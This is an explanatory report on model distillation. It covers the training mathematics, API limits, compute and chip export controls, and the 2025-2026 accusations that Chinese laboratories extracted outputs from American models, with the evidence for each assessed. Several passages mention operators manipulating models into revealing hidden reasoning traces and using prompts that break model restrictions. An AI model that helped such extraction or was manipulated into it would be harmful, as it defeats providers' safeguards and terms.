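# Distillation from frontier model outputs as a way to gain AI capability with less computing power

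## What distillation is and how one model's outputs train another

Distillation is a machine learning method in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Google researchers named the method in 2015, when they used it to compress large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and AI companies still use it for that. The developer does not have to own the teacher. Most of the strongest language models are available to paying customers through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send prompts to a model on the provider's computers and receive its responses. A developer who collects enough responses can train a rival model on them. US companies and agencies say that Chinese laboratories have done this on a large scale, in breach of the providers' terms, and that it weakens the American effort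 to hold China back by restricting advanced AI chips. How much it weakens that effort depends largely on what a student can learn from a teacher's outputs.

### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and training adjusts them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

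Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing. The model learns to predict the next token across a vast corpus that includes much of the public internet, and it picks up grammar, facts and code in the process. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer by training it on prompts paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate token by token.

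In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from example answers. It attempts a task, often many times, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one such procedure. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and for mathematics a simple rule checked whether the final answer was right. The algorithm compared each answer's score with the average for its group, so a single correct answer among 15 wrong ones had a strong effect on the parameters. The model learned nothing from a question if its answers were all right or all wrong.

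### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In its original form, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every class, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with models that classify images and speech. In their example, a good model shown a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability that it is a garbage truck, but one many times larger than the probability that it is a carrot. A student that learns these proportions learns something about how the teacher generalises, whereas the label "BMW" gives it only the right answer.

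The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the rest is too small to influence training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this through a temperature. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class i, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. The probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005% at T = 1, and about 77%, 17% and 6% at T = 4. The order is the same, but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot.

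The developer computes the teacher's softened probabilities pᵢ at a high temperature, computes the student's qᵢ at the same temperature, and adjusts the student to minimise the cross-entropy between them:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1. When the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues found it better to add a second term, with a much lower weight, that trains the student to predict them. At very high temperatures, training reduces to matching the teacher's raw scores. At moderate temperatures, the classes the teacher scores very low have less influence on the student, which helped when the student was far too small to copy everything. On a test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained without a teacher and 74 when also trained to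 match a large network, which made 67.

### Learning from text alone

Predicting the next token is also a classification task in which each token in the vocabulary is a class, so a student language model can in principle match its teacher's probabilities at every position of a text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this white-box distillation. It suits a company that holds the teacher's weights and so has full access to the model.

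An API customer usually cannot see the model's full set of token probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page limits requests to the 20 most likely tokens per position, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more in modern models, and states that support differs by model. A 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation listed token probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Two models also often split text into tokens differently, which, as Chi and colleagues point out, makes it hard to match probabilities position by position even with full access.

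What the customer does get is the text. Training on it alone is black-box or output distillation, and *SODA* (2026), a paper on improving the method, treats text-only access as the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The standard recipe is older than either. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, devised it for machine translation: train a teacher, run it over a set of inputs, and train the student on what comes out as if people had written it. The student minimises the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. For a prompt x and a response y that the teacher produced, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

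L = −Σₙ log q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual next token, given the prompt and the teacher's text up to that point. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds about 0.7. The developer averages the loss over all collected responses and adjusts the student to bring it down. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and any laboratory that can fine-tune a model can do it.

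If the teacher samples its responses from its own probabilities, the text-only loss averaged over many samples approaches the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution over responses, as Kim and Rush note in a footnote. The customer's estimate of that cross-entropy is noisy because each response shows which tokens came up but not the probabilities of the alternatives. More samples reduce the noise, but each one costs money and adds to the traffic that the provider can see. Kim and Rush instead used the single response that a search procedure ranked highest. They found that this worked well in practice, even though for German to English that response carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

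### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Both methods described so far train the student on text it did not write. At every position, the student learns to continue text that is at least as good as the teacher's. In use, it has to continue its own text. If it makes an arithmetic error in the second line of a solution, it then has to continue from a mistake that the teacher's responses may never have contained, and it tends to make more mistakes.

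On-policy distillation addresses this. The student writes the response, and the teacher supplies the feedback on it. In the version that Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out, the teacher reads the student's text and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. The student then minimises

L = average over n of D( p(· | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ), with y written by the student

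where p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and D for a measure of the distance between two distributions. The choice of D matters when the student is much smaller than the teacher. One common measure makes the student spread itself over everything the teacher might say, at the risk of producing things the teacher never would. Its mirror image makes the student concentrate on what the teacher considers likely, at a cost in variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

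This method gives the student more feedback than reinforcement learning does, because it scores every token rather than only the final answer. But the student must already be able to write a passable attempt, and this form of the method requires the teacher's probabilities.

Researchers have looked for ways to correct a student on its own work without access to the teacher's probabilities. Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's, and rewarded the student for responses that the discriminator scored as more like the teacher's. This method needs only text from the teacher. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher grade the student's attempts against written criteria, and reported better results on competition mathematics than with probability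 matching. Hiding the probabilities therefore prevents probability matching, but API customers can still train a student by correcting its own work.

### Four uses of a teacher's outputs

The most direct use of a model's outputs is as example answers for the student. The developer chooses prompts in areas where the student is weak, such as debugging code, and fine-tunes the student on the responses. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses that developers can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

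Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer, are richer training examples because a student can imitate the method as well as the result. Providers know this and withhold the raw traces. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, customers pay for the reasoning tokens but can see at most a summary of them. Anthropic likewise returns a summary of Claude's reasoning rather than the raw text, and on many of its models omits even the summary by default. Customers can still ask for a worked solution in the visible answer. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes prompts that demand detailed reasoning on hard scientific problems, and others that submit a draft chain of reasoning for the model to criticise and improve. It also notes that each of these requests can have an innocent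 purpose, which makes them hard to police.

A teacher can also help prepare the training data. It can invent tasks and scenarios for a student to practise on, and it can clean existing data by picking out duplicates, errors and poor writing. When the teacher cleans data, its own text may never appear in the training set. If a strong model marks which of a million human-written documents are worth keeping, the student trains on human writing, but the student's quality still depends partly on the teacher.

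The remaining use is grading. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and for many valuable tasks no simple rule can supply one. CNAS contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which needs no capable judge, with checking that a whole codebase still works after conversion to another programming language, which does. Hong and colleagues describe in detail how a text-only grader can work. For each prompt, the teacher compares four of its own responses with eight attempts by the student and writes four to twelve weighted criteria. It then checks every attempt against every criterion, without being told which model wrote it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt passes. In one number-theory problem, an attempt with sound algebra and an incomplete proof met criteria worth 17 of 22 points and scored 0.77, while a fluent attempt with a made-up derivation scored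 0.23. When the same judge gave each attempt a single overall mark instead, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55, which reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.15.

When a teacher model grades a student model's own attempts, counting the tokens collected from the teacher can understate its influence, because a grade may be only a few words long but still guides what the student learns.

### One problem through the pipeline

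For example, the developer might ask the teacher four times how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both, with a request to show the working and put the final number in a marked place. The four responses differ because the teacher samples its tokens. In three of them, the teacher counts 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, subtracts the 66 multiples of 15 twice because they are in both counts, and gets 401. In the fourth, it subtracts them only once and gets 467.

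A short program reads the marked number in each response, compares it with the known answer and throws away the fourth response, whose number doesn't match. Practitioners call this rejection sampling. The other three go into the fine-tuning set, each paired with the question, and training raises the probability the student assigns to each token of each solution.

A response that reaches 401 by a faulty argument still passes the check, and that argument goes into the training set. A developer without an answer key can treat the most common answer as correct or ask a model to grade the reasoning, but both methods let some errors through.

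After fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, a student can improve further through reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reward. If the student could never solve a kind of problem before fine-tuning but now solves it three times in ten, reinforcement learning can build on those successes without further help from the teacher. CNAS describes the stages of training as feeding each other in this way, which is one reason the value of a set of outputs is hard to judge from its size.

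DeepSeek ran this pipeline on its own model. Late in the training of R1, it generated responses from an intermediate version, filtered them and kept about 800,000, roughly three quarters of them on reasoning problems, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It then fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's outputs, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek reported better results from these students than from small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The procedure does not require a developer to own the teacher model.

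### What outputs do not carry

Helen Toner (2026), who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation works only as part of a larger training pipeline and cannot be used to steal an entire model. She contrasted it with the theft of a model's weights, which for a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who copies that file has the model's capabilities at once and can modify the model at will, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into developing it.

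A developer that has collected a teacher model's outputs still needs its own pretrained model, the software and chips to train it, and engineers who know how. The outputs cover only what the developer thought to ask, and they do not include the teacher's architecture, its training code or the design of the systems that ran the training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's final ability depends partly on how many outputs the developer can get and how much computing power it has for training. The Forum also warns that a student can pick up a teacher's skill at writing code without picking up much of its safety training.

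Distillation bypasses the defences that companies have built around their models' weights because it uses the models' outputs, which providers sell.

### Authorised uses

Legitimate distillation differs from the kind that companies complain about more in permission than in technique. Toner notes that Google distils its larger Gemini models into its Gemini Flash models to give customers a fast and cheap option. CNAS notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI sells a distillation service, and its API has a setting that stores a customer's responses for that purpose. Academics also distil commercial models in their research, which Toner describes as largely accepted so long as they are not building a competitor.

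Unauthorised distillation is output distillation that breaks the provider's terms or gets round its access rules. Providers and US agencies call it adversarial distillation or a distillation attack.

### Training compute and chip export controls

Compute, the computing work that goes into a model, is what connects all this to chips. A common rule of thumb puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

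with the result in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which accounts for 2 of the 6. Working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for the other 4. In models that switch on only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active ones count.

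A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take nearly 500 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would take about 17 days. The rule covers a single pass of training and leaves out abandoned runs, smaller experiments and the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, so the total computing power a laboratory uses is larger than the formula's result.

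The United States has tried to control that input. Since October 2022 the Department of Commerce has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, and it also restricts exports of the machinery for making them. It widened the rules a year later, and the government has since tightened and loosened them for particular products. This strategy, called compute denial, aims to limit a rival's AI capability by limiting its access to advanced chips. Under the formula, a developer with fewer or slower chips must train a smaller model, use fewer tokens or wait longer. It can also run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The strategy succeeds on its own terms if Chinese models arrive later, or in smaller numbers, than they otherwise would.

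CNAS judges that the controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and lists the ways Chinese developers try to make up for it: smuggled chips, rented foreign hardware, domestic chips, industrial espionage and distillation. Distillation differs from the others in where the computing happens. When a customer requests a token through an API, the provider's chips perform the roughly 2 FLOP per parameter needed to generate it, which leaves the customer's own chips free for other work.

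## What has been alleged since 2025 and what the allegations rest on

A company that sells access to an AI model can see the requests it receives, the accounts that send them and some technical details of where they come from. It usually cannot see what a customer does with the responses. An accusation of unauthorised distillation therefore rests on observed traffic and two inferences, that a particular laboratory sent the requests and that it trained a model on the responses. Outsiders can check little of this, because the providers hold the traffic records and the laboratories hold their own training records.

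### The dispute over DeepSeek's R1

The public dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose success surprised the American industry. OpenAI privately raised concerns soon afterwards. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data from OpenAI without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

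As people retold the story, they increasingly treated the investigation as if it were a finding. A year later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI and Microsoft had both claimed that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

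DeepSeek told reviewers at Nature, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the pretrained model underneath R1 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' models. It is therefore unclear how much R1 learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. A resemblance between R1 and ChatGPT is also weak evidence that DeepSeek collected outputs directly from OpenAI, since a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits from public web pages. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot test the denial directly.

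OpenAI set out a fuller case in a letter to Moolenaar's committee on 12 February 2026. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which pass requests on and so hide who sent them. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that Chinese companies were buying access from networks of unauthorised resellers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* includes a passage in which OpenAI described a shift from collecting step-by-step reasoning to longer pipelines that generate data, clean it and train a model on graded preferences.

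Most of these claims concern access to OpenAI's own service, which OpenAI is well placed to observe. Its claim that DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the next version of R1 also concerns what DeepSeek did with them. *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said other Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors. That phrase describes how useful the outputs would be, and OpenAI would need evidence from inside the laboratories to show that they were used for training.

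Google published its own complaint on the same day. It reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. Judging from their content, Google believed the campaign was meant to reproduce the model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge rather than a particular laboratory.

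### Anthropic's first accusations

Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so it considered this a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. It attributed about four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

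Anthropic linked over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. In some, users asked Claude to reason through a wide range of tasks, and in others they asked it to grade answers against written criteria for use in reinforcement learning. Users also asked Claude to rewrite questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism so they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Several accounts sent requests in the same patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator ran them. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each prompt, to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers.

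Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The exchanges concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic said that the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

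The MiniMax campaign involved over 13 million exchanges and targeted agentic coding and tool use. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and the infrastructure that carried the requests, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. It found the campaign before MiniMax released the model that Anthropic says the responses were helping to train. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

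This is the most persuasive of the three cases because the sequence of events suggests that MiniMax was collecting responses for training. But MiniMax may have switched quickly for a more ordinary reason, since a company that uses Claude to write its software would also want the newest version.

Anthropic inferred the purpose of all three campaigns mainly from their patterns. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of variations on such prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Repetition on that scale is good evidence that someone was collecting responses systematically. It is weaker evidence of what they did with the responses, because a laboratory comparing its own model with Claude on a large test also sends thousands of similar prompts.

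Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It said it published the post to make the evidence available to everyone concerned. The post contains counts, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but no logs or account records. Anthropic also did not specify which metadata fields identified the researchers, which matters because a work email address in a request would be far stronger evidence than a location near the company's office.

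Anthropic also has an interest in the argument because it competes with these laboratories and supports chip export controls. It wrote in the same post that their recent advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its traffic records can support the counts, but not a claim about how much the laboratories' progress depends on extracted capabilities.

### The letter about Alibaba

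On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about what he called industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he accused mostly China-based actors of hiding behind proxy accounts and using prompts that break a model's restrictions. Lawfare quotes the memo's estimate of tens of thousands of such accounts, which is close to the number Anthropic had published two months earlier. The estimate may therefore come from Anthropic's claim rather than from independent evidence.

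Anthropic next accused Alibaba, a much larger company. In a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. These figures come from *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story published by Euronext. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

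Spread evenly over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 640,000 a day, or roughly 26 per account. A programmer could send that many, so few of these accounts would have stood out individually. The accusation therefore depends on how Anthropic grouped the accounts and linked the group to Alibaba.

In its letter to the senators, Anthropic also predicted that such campaigns would help Chinese companies sooner reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, one of its most advanced models, Lawfare reports. Whether they would depends on how well distillation works, which a count of exchanges does not measure.

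Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that developers everywhere use distillation and that the accusation was meant to hold back Chinese technology.

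### Seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic published much larger figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It said that since February it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and it again claimed high confidence in its attributions. The table lists these figures beside Anthropic's earlier ones.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
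|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three laboratories |
| | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | not stated separately |
| Letter, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |
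| | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The periods covered by the two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The laboratories also can't be ranked by their totals, because the periods are too different in length. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is a higher daily rate than Moonshot's 23 million in three months.

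In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which uses only the February and June counts. SCSP cautions that these are allegations from the provider and that nobody has independently verified them. The paper's total of 44.8 million exchanges adds Anthropic's rounded February figure to the Alibaba figure. Adding the separate figures for the four laboratories gives 45.35 million.

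Anthropic described the Alibaba operation as the largest it had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The operators used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic also said that the responses had helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It found that some of the accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different laboratories often use the same proxy services. This complicates the counting, since one account's traffic may belong to several customers. According to SCSP, the presence of one of these services, known as transfer stations, does not prove that all its customers are distilling.

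Anthropic made a new kind of accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek, saying that both had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its responses as their own models' work. Anthropic also said that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training, while DeepSeek selected customers who were using certain coding tools. Some of the forwarded material was highly sensitive, including live passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from Chengdu that a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military had uploaded to what they thought was Kimi.

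If this account is right, some of the traffic served paying customers. Those exchanges could later become training examples, but Anthropic does not say how many did.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the amount of training data in Zhipu's case too. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, sent Claude more than 3 million requests in ten days, and Anthropic found that most were to clean up text Zhipu had already collected. In other requests, Zhipu asked Claude to judge responses, filter data and write tasks. One document might therefore have passed through Claude several times before it reached the training set, and many exchanges may not have added a new example.

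Anthropic's allegations against Xiaomi, the electronics company that develops the MiMo models, rest on observed traffic and a guess about motive. Anthropic says Xiaomi recorded its own users' conversations and coding sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, mostly as a free trial of a MiMo model was ending. Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi might have offered the trial to attract sessions it could reuse, but companies also commonly use free trials to launch products.

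Anthropic says MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred from this that MiniMax had set up the service to collect conversations for training. The inference is plausible, but MiniMax could also have set it up to make money by reselling popular American models to people who cannot buy them directly.

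SenseTime got some of its material by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, rather than through accounts it controlled. Anthropic could still see part of what SenseTime did with the material, because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. This is closer to observing the training itself than the usual method of inferring it from prompts and accounts, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it.

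### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The accusation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

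The agencies were more specific than any provider about which models had been used to train which others. They said that Moonshot had used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said that MiniMax had used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model, that StepFun had used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4, and that Alibaba had used Claude models and GPT-5 for its models' software engineering and customer service dialogue. According to the agencies, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

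They listed 12 American models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although several of the 12 were released after both. They also disputed DeepSeek's published training cost.

Moonshot's list has 18 entries, but one is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, and two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same Google model. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot give dates, models and skills, but no accounts or records. They do not show how much the agencies relied on their own intelligence and how much on information from the American companies. If the agencies had their own sources, the advisory would be the most important independent support for the providers' claims.

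The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but even a large campaign can supply only a small part of what goes into a model. Showing that distillation is the core would require knowing how much other data the companies trained on and how their models would perform without the American outputs.

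The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns "likely" went on with its knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this alleges awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* says China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

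None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, while a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 earlier in the summer, and in July the company denied that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

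Anthropic's September report does not clearly support the agencies' claim that Moonshot obtained outputs from Fable 5. It describes Moonshot sending requests mainly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. It describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu, and Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot obtained Fable's outputs from resellers or through accounts that Anthropic did not identify, but neither explains how Moonshot would have obtained them.

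### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

By 30 September OpenAI had reached a firmer view, and it announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning traces. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining access to stored conversations.

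The activity began at a low level in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of extraction. It then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI said it did not know whether one actor was behind all the activity, but it attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot.

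This accusation is narrower than most. Connecting individuals with a company does not show that the company directed them, and the size of the cluster matters a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Johnson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

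*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper by outside researchers dated 10 August, showed that customers could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks stopped working after the researchers alerted the providers. OpenAI accepted that the weaknesses were real. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the research also suggested that Moonshot might have found a way to obtain such reasoning, and implicated a Z.ai model. This is the nearest thing to independent evidence against particular laboratories, but it does not confirm the providers' counts or identify who controlled the accounts.

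### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In late October the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest releases. According to the Reuters account in The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, the report cited people with direct knowledge of the matter and named DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, released on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

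The claim concerns how the companies trained their models, which a provider can seldom observe from its traffic. If the sources worked on the training or saw records of it, their testimony would supply the evidence that the earlier accusations most lacked. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge whether they did. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the claim. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither did OpenAI, whose records could show whether the two companies had collected Astra's outputs.

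## Three views of how much distillation matters

People who accept most of these accusations still disagree about how much the Chinese laboratories have gained. Some see distillation as a way around chip controls that otherwise work, and want the US government to help stop it. Others think it helps, but less than reinforcement learning and good engineering. A third group, which includes the Chinese government, regards it as ordinary practice that nobody can prevent, and objects to calling it theft.

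### A leak in the chip controls

Anthropic, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, hold the first view, which starts from the premise that the chip controls work. CNAS argues that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to compete with American ones but are short of computing power, and that the outputs of American models make up for part of the shortage. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, and that a laboratory that trains on their models' outputs gets some of the benefit without the expense. If this continues, IAPS argues, American companies will have less reason to invest.

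CNAS's central claim is that a stronger model's outputs let a follower improve its own model more at each stage of training. Gains at one stage carry over to the next, so better examples for fine-tuning also lead to better results from reinforcement learning. The developer can then add the improved model's outputs to the pretraining data for its next model, so the next round starts from a higher level. A laboratory without a stronger teacher has to find all these improvements through its own models' attempts, on its own chips.

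Developers can also reuse the answers they buy. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for Chinese teams, which pay for a hard question once and can then keep training on the answer. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters story, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

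Distilled skills also spread between laboratories, because many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. Once one of them has distilled a skill from an American model, the others can distil it from that laboratory's model without using the American one. This makes a single successful campaign more serious, and it means a provider has to stop every campaign, rather than most of them, to keep the skill from spreading.

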